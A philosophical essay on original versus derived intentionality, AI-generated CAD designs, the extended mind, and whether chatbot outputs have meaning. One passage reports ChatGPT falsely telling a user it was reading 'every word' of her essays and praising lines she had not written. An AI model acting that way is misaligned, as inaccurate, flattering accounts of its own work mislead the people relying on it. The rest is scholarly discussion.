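These claims do not fit together easily. If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, calling human intentionality derived is not very informative. And if natural selection has original intentionality, then original intentionality exists. Dennett makes the claim about natural selection only conditionally, so he is not necessarily contradicting himself, but the survival robot thought experiment supports at most the claims about humans.

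Aizawa and Adams think that Dennett establishes none of the four for thoughts. In a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH*, Adams says that Dennett and others blur causal and semantic derivation. Evolution caused the first mind to exist, so that mind's thoughts were causally derived. They would be semantically derived only if another mind had given them their meaning, and no other mind existed yet. The detector's state gets its content from the franchise holder's desire for quarter-balboas, but natural selection had no thought about 53rd Street from which Inga's thought could get its content.

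This seems right, and it undermines Dennett's claim that our intentionality is derived in just the way that books' and maps' is. It does not affect his point about indeterminacy. It also supports the view that the robot's intentionality is not all derived from its builder. Haugeland counted intentionality as derivative only if it comes from something else with the same content. If the robot makes a plan about a danger that its builder never imagined, none of the builder's thoughts had that content.

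Haugeland's definition also needs to cover content that rules determine without anybody having had it in mind, like the row "2429" in the long multiplication. If the builder set a code for the robot's states in advance, a new plan could get its content from that code. It is much less clear that the content came from anyone if the robot developed its own way of keeping track of dangers. Adams accepts that a machine could have a mind, but only if its symbols meant something to it because of its own interactions with its environment.

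### Can natural selection do what a designer does?

Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that Dennett's case rests on a misunderstanding of natural selection. For people to be in the same position as computers, selection would have to explain human intentionality the way a programmer's design explains what a program is for.

One of Nanay's objections to Dennett draws on the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who holds that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a mutation gives a woman a useful trait that her brother lacks. He dies young, and she has a daughter who inherits the trait. The daughter has it because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived. On Sober's view, selection explains why the trait is common but not why she has it. Karen Neander replied that selection can help to explain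 traits when it is cumulative, with changes building up over generations. Nanay argues only that Dennett relies on one side of an open dispute, and does not claim that Sober's argument is conclusive.

His other objection would hold even if Sober were wrong. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his care. Derivation requires more than a partial explanation. A corkscrew meets this requirement because its maker designed it, or others of its type, to open bottles, which is enough to explain its function. But selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so it can give her heart a function only if hers belongs to the same type as theirs.

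Nanay argues that nothing suitable makes them the same type:

- Sharing a function would make the explanation circular, because function is what selection was supposed to explain.
- Sharing a shape would exclude malformed hearts, and fish hearts differ a good deal from those of mammals.
- Descent from copies of the same genes would put an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

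Counting only recent ancestors does not help, he says, because the eagle's eyes are the same type as the amphibian's. The difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but began to favour forelimbs for something new. On his account, deciding which ancestors are recent enough requires appealing to function again.

We may be able to avoid the circle by saying that a heart is for pumping because it descends from organs whose pumping, in recent generations, helped their owners to reproduce. This describes what the earlier organs did without mentioning the function of the present one. If Nanay is right, however, philosophers who hope that evolution explains original content would have the same problem as Dennett, because teleosemantics also relies on past selection. Nanay adds that his argument does not show that computers cannot think or that their intentionality differs from ours.

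### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defends the contrast between people and computers without relying on who designed what. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories, and Searle was responding to some researchers' claims that it understood them. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention this.

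Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. The people outside call the papers they send in "stories" and "questions" and the papers he returns "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word, and the symbols mean something only to the people outside. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

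The systems reply is that Searle is only part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still not know that the story was about a hamburger.

This answer is not decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes David Cole's response. One program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, and the two sets of answers might express different memories and opinions, none of them Searle's. If anyone understood the questions, it would not be Searle, so his failure to understand does not show that nobody does. Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that his head contains a second mind, and it may be, but the thought experiment does not show that it is.

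According to the robot reply, a computer could attach meanings to its symbols if it had cameras and could move around. Searle replies that some of the shapes coming into his room might be from a camera, and some of those going out might control motors, without his knowing it. On a causal theory of content, he would not need to know, because the symbols' connections to the world would be enough to give them meaning. The dispute is then about whether meaning requires somebody to be aware of it.

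Searle says that brains are machines, and that a manufactured machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think. He leaves it to science to discover whether materials unlike those in the brain could have those powers. He therefore rejects the starting premise of Dennett's argument, that no artefact has original intentionality. If he denies that the robot has thoughts, his reason is that it has only a program, not that somebody built it. Dennett's step from a designed robot to designed people therefore does not work against him. But Searle still needs to explain which powers of the brain matter, and he does not.

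### Content from experience

Searle later tied intentionality more closely to consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, though the entry notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support this. Inga's belief about the museum meets this requirement even while she is thinking about lunch, because the belief could become conscious.

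Other philosophers hold that original content comes from experience, and that all other content derives from it in some way. This view is known as phenomenal intentionality. On this view, someone who sees a red ball has an experience that presents a red ball, and this does not depend on evolution, training or an interpreter. Unlike teleosemantics, phenomenal intentionality allows Swampman to have thoughts from his first moment, provided he is conscious. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) draws on a similar idea when it defines intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object as presented to that subject.

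Phenomenal intentionality gives believers in deeper facts an answer to Dennett's challenge, since people have experiences and coin detectors presumably do not. It also explains why people feel so sure of what they mean. But Jones's experience is the same whether he is looking at a horse or a schmorse, so it cannot determine which one he is thinking about. Defenders can say that his experience presents only an animal that looks a certain way, but then his surroundings or history must determine which kind of animal he is thinking about. Abstract thoughts are also hard to distinguish by experience, since thinking about a figure with 1,000 sides may feel no different from thinking about one with 1,001.

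Dennett himself replies that Searle confuses having meaning with being conscious of it. Dennett's example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls other eggs out of the nest and so removes its rivals for food. He says the behaviour has that meaning for the chick, although the chick has no inkling of it. Someone who ties meaning to experience can answer that the behaviour has a function but nothing in the chick is about rivals. The example will persuade only those who already think functions are enough for content.

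### What the views imply for machines

Adams and Aizawa hold that derived and non-derived content differ in kind. *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (Aizawa, 2011) attributes the difference to how a thing gets its content. A machine could therefore have non-derived content, as people do, if its symbols got their content from its own dealings with the world. Searle bases the distinction on the causal powers of the brain instead, so no improvement in a program would give a machine non-derived content.

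Dennett sees a difference of degree between the coin detector, the robot and the person. A machine moves up the scale as descriptions of its beliefs and goals explain more of what it does. This kind of evidence becomes important with chatbots. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. It defines intentionality as having a finite structure that produces correct and independent outputs over some range of tasks, whether in silicon or in living tissue, and counts current language models as having it. This leaves open what makes an output correct. If an output is correct only because competent judges accept it, the standard comes from outside the system, as it did for the coin detector.

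If content comes from experience, a robot must be conscious to have thoughts of its own. Four centuries of learning would not give an unconscious robot any, even if it protected its sleeper perfectly. A conscious robot could have them from the moment someone switched it on. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so on this view nobody can yet tell from a robot's behaviour whether its plans are about anything.

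## A bracket drawn in CAD and a bracket requested in words

Unlike a notebook, computer-aided design (CAD) software works out parts of a design that its user never draws. Generative AI can produce a whole design from a sentence. An engineer can get a metal bracket either way, so a bracket is a useful case for asking whether the machine ever contributes meaning as well as labour.

### What the design file holds

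Suppose a designer draws a flat bracket with two bolt holes in a parametric CAD program. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) describes the file such a program produces as containing geometry (curves, surfaces and solids with definite coordinates), constraints on sizes and positions, and a history of the steps that built the shape. If the designer sets the centre of a hole at half the bracket's width and then changes the width from 2 to 3, the software moves the centre from 1 to 1.5. She can also label a dimension "bolt hole diameter". The label does not affect the shape, but it helps a colleague follow the file.

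The designer might then export the bracket as an STL file, a common format for 3D printing. An STL file approximates the surface with flat triangles and lists the coordinates of their corners, but the format has no field for a unit. The same numbers can therefore describe two very different objects:

| Dimension | Number in the file | Size if the unit is the millimetre | Size if the unit is the inch |
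|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 3 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Width | 2 | 2 mm | 50.8 mm |
| Thickness | 0.25 | 0.25 mm | 6.35 mm |

A bracket 3 mm long would be shorter than a grain of rice, so anyone who opened the file could guess that the designer meant inches. But inches are correct because she and the workshop have agreed to use them. If they had agreed on millimetres, the same file would describe the tiny bracket, much as the coin detector's state Q meant something different in Panama.

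*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on industrial designs and requires all STL files to be in millimetres. But its measures of overlap between shapes ignore uniform differences in size, so they would not penalise a bracket that was 25.4 times too large.

Many other CAD formats record a unit, but the meaning of "mm" also depends on convention. One part in Chen and colleagues' test has a central hole of 50.8 mm, a rear disk of 152.4 mm and smaller openings of 19.05 mm. These are exactly 2, 6 and 0.75 inches, so someone probably designed the part in inches and converted the dimensions.

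A milling machine can cut the bracket without anybody reading the numbers because people have built their agreement about units into it. In the code that controls most such machines, G20 selects inches and G21 selects millimetres.

When a CAD file and a metal bracket do not match, which one is wrong depends on why people made the file. If the file is a design for a new bracket and a hole ends up in the wrong place, the workshop has made a mistake. But if someone made an identical file to record the shape of an old bracket, the mistake is in the file.

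### Results that nobody foresaw

The designer now wants to know whether the bracket is strong enough. Suppose she bolts one end to a wall and hangs a load from the other. If she ignores the holes, a standard formula gives the highest bending stress:

stress = 6FL / (bt²)

Here F is the force, L the length, b the width and t the thickness. With a force of 100 newtons and the sizes in the table in inches, the stress is about 22 newtons per square millimetre, which steel can easily bear. If the program treated the same numbers as millimetres, it would calculate a stress of 14,400 newtons per square millimetre, more than any steel could bear.

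Engineering software usually divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how they pull on one another, so it can find high stress where the designer did not expect it, such as beside a hole. It can also look for a better shape. The designer specifies the supports, the load and the amount of metal, and the program repeatedly moves material to where it adds the most stiffness. The result may look more like a branching bone than a bracket, and nobody needs to have imagined it beforehand.

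In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable mechanical computer, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He rejected the related claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him. He thought the claim depended on the false assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

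One of Babbage's demonstrations shows why surprise is a poor test of original content. As Sarkar (2024) recounts in *Intention Is All You Need*, Babbage set up his earlier calculating machine, the Difference Engine, to count from 1 to 100 by ones and then continue with 102, 104 and 106. He used the demonstration to argue that a miracle could be part of God's plan from the start. A spectator who expected 101 would be surprised and one who had heard about the trick would not, but the numerals meant the same to both.

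Lovelace's remark is false if originating something means producing information that nobody had. The stress calculation does that, and Turing's reply explains how it can. If originating means giving a result its content, her remark holds for the CAD program. The program's stress figure represents force per unit of area because engineers defined stress that way and programmers followed their definition. In a simple shape-optimising program, 1 might stand for a small block of metal and 0 for an empty space. That rule gives meaning even to arrangements nobody has thought of, just as decimal notation gives meaning to the answer to a long multiplication nobody has done before.

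Turing also asked whether anyone can be sure that their original work did not simply grow from what others taught them. This is a good reason not to hold machines to a stricter standard of novelty than people. But given Adams's distinction between causal and semantic derivation, it does not show that a stress figure and a human thought get their content in the same way.

### Requesting the bracket in a sentence

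Someone who cannot use CAD software can now ask for a metal bracket for a kitchen shelf, with two screw holes. A language model writes a program that builds the shape, and CAD software runs it. In some systems the model writes the program once, while in others it works as an agent that can run the program, see any errors and try again.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 such agents on 100 tasks in September 2026. They scored each design on its match in shape (g) and on the stated dimensions (s), then combined the scores as 2gs/(g + s), so a design gets zero if either score is zero. The best average scores were 84.66% for rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, 55.48% for creating parts from text, and 44.37% for creating a part and then editing it, each achieved by a different system. These percentages are not the proportion of tasks that a system got right.

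A program can get every stated dimension right and still build the wrong shape. On a connector with 44 listed dimensions, two systems met all 44 but scored only 0.265 for shape, for an overall score of 0.419. They may have lost some of those points unfairly, since the shape score depends partly on how the software divides a surface into faces. Li and colleagues similarly note that a program that runs without errors may still leave out a bracket's mounting holes. In their tests, GPT-5.5's programs ran on 93% of tasks, but the surfaces those programs produced overlapped the correct ones by an average of only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match.

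The text tasks in Chen and colleagues' test list the part's required dimensions, but the request for a shelf bracket gives none. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Clarify Before You Draw* that models trained for CAD tend to invent missing dimensions, so they trained a second model to ask the user questions first. They tested it on 2,469 requests, about 60% of which had missing or conflicting dimensions. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model released in 2025, had a mean error of 7.80 on their measure of distance between shapes. The error was 0.85 when it wrote its program after the second model had asked its questions. Another language model played the user in this test, but the system that asked questions also did best in a smaller trial with people. Newer models may guess better, but they still cannot get a thickness from a request that does not mention one.

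The problem of units comes up again when instructions conflict. Yuan and colleagues discuss a description of a ring that includes an outer radius of 0.1293, an instruction to scale the drawing by 0.2586, and a finished width of 0.2586. Without scaling, the width is 2 × 0.1293, which is exactly 0.2586, but with scaling it is 2 × 0.1293 × 0.2586, or about 0.067. The scaling step is left over from older systems that could handle only numbers within a fixed range. A reader who knows this can work out the intended width, but a program that follows every instruction will make the ring about a quarter as wide as it should be.

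For the shelf bracket, the model might give a thickness of 3 mm, 5 mm screw holes and rounded corners. It also sets the coordinate origin, the names of the parts and the order for building them. Ordinary CAD software also fills in values the user leaves out, but a programmer chose each of those defaults. Nobody wrote a rule that brackets for kitchen shelves are 3 mm thick. The thickness comes from the model's training, and often partly from a random choice among likely tokens.

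Sarkar concludes that generative AI supplies intention, by which he means a plan for what to make, as well as carrying it out. He points to studies in which people who use it produce more similar work, which he calls mechanised convergence. Individual users may not notice any influence, but if a thousand people ask for a shelf bracket and most receive one 3 mm thick, the pattern did not come from their requests. Sarkar traces such patterns to the training data and to developers' choices. His argument is about where the plan comes from, so it leaves open where the meaning of the resulting file comes from.

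### Suggestions that people adopt

*Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a conversation about the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. A speaker calls Deleuze inspiring, starts to criticize his writing, and cannot find the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish his sentence. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that the speaker already held this opinion and has made the word his own. They expect AI to offer more and more suggestions of this kind.

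Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see this as a change in what tools do. On one account of pottery, a pot takes form as the potter's hands meet the resistance of the clay, but only the potter acts with a purpose. Generative AI is like clay that anticipates the potter's movements and starts to shape itself. It is a second source of what they call purpose-structured contributions, which they distinguish from purposeful ones that only an agent can make. A model's contributions have the structure of purposeful work because people wrote its training data for their own purposes, and developers then trained it further to give answers people wanted.

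Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the mixed process "midtended cognition", because it lies between intending something oneself and extending one's mind with a tool. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's own intentional making of something, and she keeps some sense of having made it. A designer would be doing this if software proposed each edge or hole as she drew and she accepted some proposals and changed others. Typing one sentence and receiving a finished bracket would instead be what they call conversation, since the two sides exchange complete pieces of work. They think programmers who constantly use code completion already come close to midtended cognition.

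When Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence, it offered "dense and abstract for some readers", a milder criticism than "abstruse". A hesitant speaker might have accepted it just as readily. If so, his opinion was not definite before the suggestion, and the person or program that made the suggestion helped determine what he said. But neither the colleague nor ChatGPT determined what "abstruse" or "dense" means in English.

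Accepting a suggestion is also weak evidence that one already had the idea. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who cannot decide on a wine until AI glasses suggest one. The wine suits the diner's taste and the meal, but two others on the list would have done so equally well, and the maker of this one had paid for the recommendation. A designer who accepts a suggested thickness of 3 mm may similarly have had no view about the thickness until she saw the suggestion.

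Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo hold that generative AI has only derived intentionality but, unlike earlier artefacts, produces further things with derived intentionality. For example, an AI trained on traffic data could design a new arrangement of road signs for a city. They call such a system second-order and its products third-order. These orders count the steps between people and a product, but they do not show whether any step adds something new. A photocopy of a photocopy is also two steps from the original and adds nothing. The bracket's thickness is new, since no training document gave the thickness of this bracket.

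In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) objects to treating the machine as a contributor at all. She sees AI as a relationship in which an artefact seems to do some human mental work, and which always depends on human thinking, even if that thinking is hard to see. She includes the abacus and the pocket calculator. A calculator's user has to know which numbers and operation to enter and can check the answer, whereas a chatbot's user contributes only a prompt, and much of the human work behind the reply is hidden.

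Guest's contrast fits the two brackets well. The designer who calculated the stress knew what she was asking for, whereas the person who typed a sentence may not know that thickness matters. Guest is also right that what the model learned about brackets comes from people. However, none of those people chose 3 mm for this shelf, so finding the human work behind the model does not identify anyone who made that choice.

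### Extending the notebook to AI

The extended mind thesis suggests that we could also treat the model as part of the designer's own mind. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Andy Clark says that outside information counts as part of someone's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what their brain knows. He also says that people will routinely extend their minds with personalised AI.

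The 3 mm thickness does not fit the Otto example well. Otto's notebook contains "53rd Street" because he had once accepted that information, but the designer had never considered the thickness before the AI model generated it. Otto can also rely on having his notebook with him. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend themselves with generative AI become vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes it unavailable.

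More generally, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo doubt the common philosophical assumption that the less a person notices a tool, the more it belongs to her own activity. They discuss a tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements to improve her shots. She may not notice the racket, even though it changes what she does as well as carrying out what she wants.

Clark has also considered whether an AI system could be in Otto's position. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a system called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, totaling about 980,000 words. They divided the text into passages and stored each with a vector representing it. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. The language model then answers in Clark's style. When asked "Who is Otto?" without the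 passages or an instruction to imitate Clark, the model wrote about Otto as a Germanic name. With the passages, it described the man with the notebook.

Smart and colleagues consider two reasons to deny that the database is part of Digital Andy's extended memory. The first is that the model had evidently been trained on Clark's work, since it answered some questions nearly as well when they only prompted it to imitate him. They do not find this decisive, because Inga could use a notebook even if she also remembered the address, and the notebook would matter whenever she relied on it. The second is that Otto decides to look in his notebook, whereas the application searches the database before the model does anything. They conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that the three disagree about how much it matters. Newer models that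 control when to search avoid this problem.

As with Otto's notebook, a positive verdict would not make the database a source of original content.

### What it would take to be an agent

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe AI contributions as purpose-structured instead of purposeful because they think that language models are not agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the argument. They rely on enactive theories, which explain minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, and they set three conditions for agency:

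1. *Individuality.* The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
2. *Normativity.* Its own continued existence makes some things good or bad for it.
3. *Interactional asymmetry.* It regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms, and so is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its membrane and the rest of its body, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it moves itself to where there is more. The third condition is needed because things can go well for a system through no action of its own, as when a nurse looks after a patient.

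Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it. They argue that it fails the second because its developers choose the error measure that training reduces, and nothing the model does puts its existence at risk. They say it partly fails the third because it waits for a prompt, though it also takes in its own earlier output and, with suitable software, can direct its later steps.

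Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that ChatGPT does not notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them. The agents in the newer CAD tests run their own programs, read the error messages and make corrections without a user present. One of the leading systems in Chen and colleagues' test averaged 31 minutes per task. Such systems are much less passive, but the first two conditions are unaffected, because a fallen shelf is still a problem for its owner and not for the system.

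The deeper dispute is whether an agent's goals must come from keeping itself in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models would easily count as agents under theories that define minds by how they process information. Dennett's survival robot would come closer than a chatbot to meeting the enactive conditions because it has to find energy and avoid destruction, even though its builder gave it those tasks.

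Whether a model is an agent also does not settle whether its output has content, because a model, like the petrol gauge, could produce output that is about something without being an agent. The conditions for agency help to decide whether the model is a designer with purposes of its own.

### Choosing a thickness and giving "3 mm" a meaning

Suppose the designer rolls a die to choose the thickness and gets a 3. The die sets the thickness but doesn't give "3 mm" its meaning. A language model chooses far more sensibly, because its choice depends on words such as "shelf" and "metal", and it can give reasons for the choice. But the number it writes in the file still means 3 mm by the same convention. So the number's meaning can come entirely from people even when neither the user nor an explicit rule set the thickness. This leaves open whether the states inside the model that led to the choice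 have content of their own, which depends on what training can do.

The distinction is less sharp when the request is vague. Suppose the user asks for a "friendlier" bracket, and the model gives it wide, rounded corners. English has no settled standard for what makes a bracket friendly, and the user may have had nothing definite in mind. If her colleagues like the result and start calling all such corners friendly, the word will have a new use that began with the model's output. They could equally have started using the word this way after seeing a bracket worn smooth by the sea. Unlike the sea, the model was responding to the word "friendlier", but in both cases the new use depends on the colleagues adopting it.

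## A chatbot that writes "Peano" or "bat"

The "3 mm" in a design file has its ordinary meaning even if a language model chose the number. Other words that models write, such as "Peano" or "bat", would seem to have their ordinary meanings too. Some linguists and philosophers disagree and hold that a model's words mean nothing. The best-known argument for this view is a story about an octopus.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

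In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

A notices nothing while she sends small talk. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered such messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know which words refer to which things.

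Bender and Koller define the form of language as its observable side, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what the speaker intends to communicate with it. A second set of pairs matches each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same every time the expression is used. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn either set of pairs from it, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

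They also predicted that the octopus's messages would eventually expose it. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable answers to such questions, partly because their training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and spears, while the octopus had seen only two people's messages.

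Neither good answers nor the octopus's ignorance settles whether the answers mean anything. A telegraph operator who knows no English can still send a meaningful English message. Bender and Koller say that A makes sense of the octopus's messages by giving them the meaning that English associates with them. But if the messages are in English, they already have that meaning. So the dispute is about what it takes for a string of letters to be in English.

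### Luke's message about Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might happen to trace them in the sand, as in Putnam's example, or a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, might send them in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

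Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. His message is false, but it would be true if a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because his "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. So something else must connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, say the connection is causal, because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

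This is a form of externalism, the view that what words refer to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have said the same things about "water", but people on Earth were talking about H₂O and those on Twin Earth about XYZ. Reference can also depend on experts. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false if she calls an elm a beech, because she defers to people who know the difference.

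A model's training text is therefore more than form, because its words have histories. The history of "Peano" leads back to Peano whether or not the model has access to that history. Bender and Koller are right that nobody could work out what a word refers to from its shape, but Luke did not do that either.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument removes one objection to the claim that models' words refer, namely that models have no experience of the things they write about. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer, and they leave open whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. Perhaps a speaker must at least intend to use the name as her community does. They find this requirement plausible if a small child could have the intention, but they do not decide whether models have it.

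They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example is good evidence that someone can refer to things after learning about them only through text. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so the example does not help decide whether a speaker needs intentions to refer.

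### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots' words are meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots' words have meaning and that meaning doesn't require intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it does, and conclude that chatbots' words are meaningless.

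Their case for intentions starts from ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may be talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and which one seems to depend on what she intends. Suppose she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners could easily interpret her words as true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about.

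Other expressions raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" seems to be about Maya's glasses until the reader learns that Sita cannot see far without her own. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true when the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false when she is comparing him with people in general.

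These cases show at most that some of a model's sentences are indefinite. To reach their general conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any expression could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker must somehow tie her words to the conventions of one. An implicit intention is enough for this, even if she never thinks about conventions. Sita has such an intention if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

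They give several reasons for denying that models have even implicit intentions:

- The software that cuts text into tokens goes by how often strings of letters occur, so its tokens often do not match units of meaning.
- The token for "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Similar networks can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in a language model's vectors records that they stand for words.
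- Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens.
- Software picks each token partly at random, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

The randomness cannot support a general conclusion, because an engineer can turn it off. The other reasons need more discussion.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain that outputs seem meaningful because readers give them an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent English speaker produced them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. On their view, the answer means nothing, and there is no fact about whether "bat" refers to the animal or the sports equipment. The reader can still learn from the answer because she takes "bat" to mean the animal, the only reading that makes the answer relevant and likely to teach her something.

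Stone and Stojnić argue that we can explain what is wrong with a chatbot's bad answers only if those answers really mean something. In 2025, Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines that she had not written. People who call those statements false treat them as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the statements are false given the meaning that people pretend they have. Both sides can explain the complaint, so it does not show which is right.

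### Does "bat" get only one vector?

The claim about "bat" is the easiest part of the argument to check, and it is true only of the first step, before attention adjusts the vector to its context. An invented example with two numbers per vector shows the effect. Let the first number be high for words to do with animals and the second for words to do with sport:

bat = (1, 1)  cave = (2, 0)  innings = (0, 2)

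If the network gives equal weight to "bat" and to one earlier word, the new vector for "bat" is

after "cave": ½(1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5)

after "innings": ½(1, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5)

So the vector for "bat" starts out the same in both texts but soon differs. Real vectors are much longer, and their entries are rarely so easy to interpret.

Stone and Stojnić use the word "racket" to explain how training produces this difference. The model has to predict "serve" and "fault" near some occurrences of the word and "din" and "banging" near others, so training pushes the vectors for the two kinds of occurrence apart. Their evidence includes a 2019 study by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who examined the vectors that an early language model called BERT computed for the same word in many sentences. The vectors for "die" formed separate groups for the verb, the cube used in games and the German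 article. A simple program could identify a word's sense from such vectors, and it did better with vectors from later layers.

Models' definitions do not always reflect a word's different senses. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) tested how models define homonyms, which are words with the same form but unrelated meanings, and found that asking for simpler language made the definitions less sensitive to those meanings. However, a request to define a single word gives the model little context for telling them apart.

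In most chatbots, the vector for each token can reflect only the text up to that point, so the vector for "bat" in "A bat is stuck in the window" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence. If the sentence comes at the start of a conversation, there may be no fact about which kind of bat it concerns. But in the answer about flying mammals, the network has already processed the question, and the word "mammals" is part of why "bat" became a likely next word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an inner state involving the vector for "bat" could not settle which kind of bat the output is about, but they overlook that the state that led to the output also reflects the context.

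The one-vector claim is therefore false of the network as a whole. The point about tokens is also weaker than it seemed, because later layers can combine the pieces of a word. But none of this shows that the vectors are about bats, since two groups of vectors could be distinct without either standing for an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations.

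But their account of implicit intentions causes them a problem. Sita had such an intention because one of two distinct inner states led her to say "bat". A model also has distinct inner states that lead it to produce the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to show that the model's states, unlike Sita's, have no content, and pointing to the starting vector does not show this.

### Napoleon the aardvark

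Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example of Kripke's against the argument about Peano. Someone hears the name "Napoleon" from people who use it for the emperor, and she gives it to her pet aardvark. When she uses the name for her pet, she is not referring to the emperor. Kripke concluded that a speaker inherits a name's reference only if she intends to use the name for the same thing as the person she got it from. If so, Luke refers to Peano partly because he has that intention, and a model without it cannot inherit the reference.

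The example shows that a new intention can break the link with earlier uses, but not that the link lasts only if each speaker intends to keep it. The aardvark's owner broke the link by naming an animal, and a model that repeats "Peano" from its training text does nothing like that. Stone and Stojnić say that she introduced a second word spelled "Napoleon". This explains why nobody can say "Napoleon lost at Waterloo and needs a bath" and mean the emperor in the first half and the aardvark in the second.

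They cite slips of the tongue as evidence that words can have meaning without the matching intention. A speaker who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" instead. She has then said something false about rats without intending to use that word. On their account, the word's meaning depends on which item her brain selected from its store of words and where that item came from.

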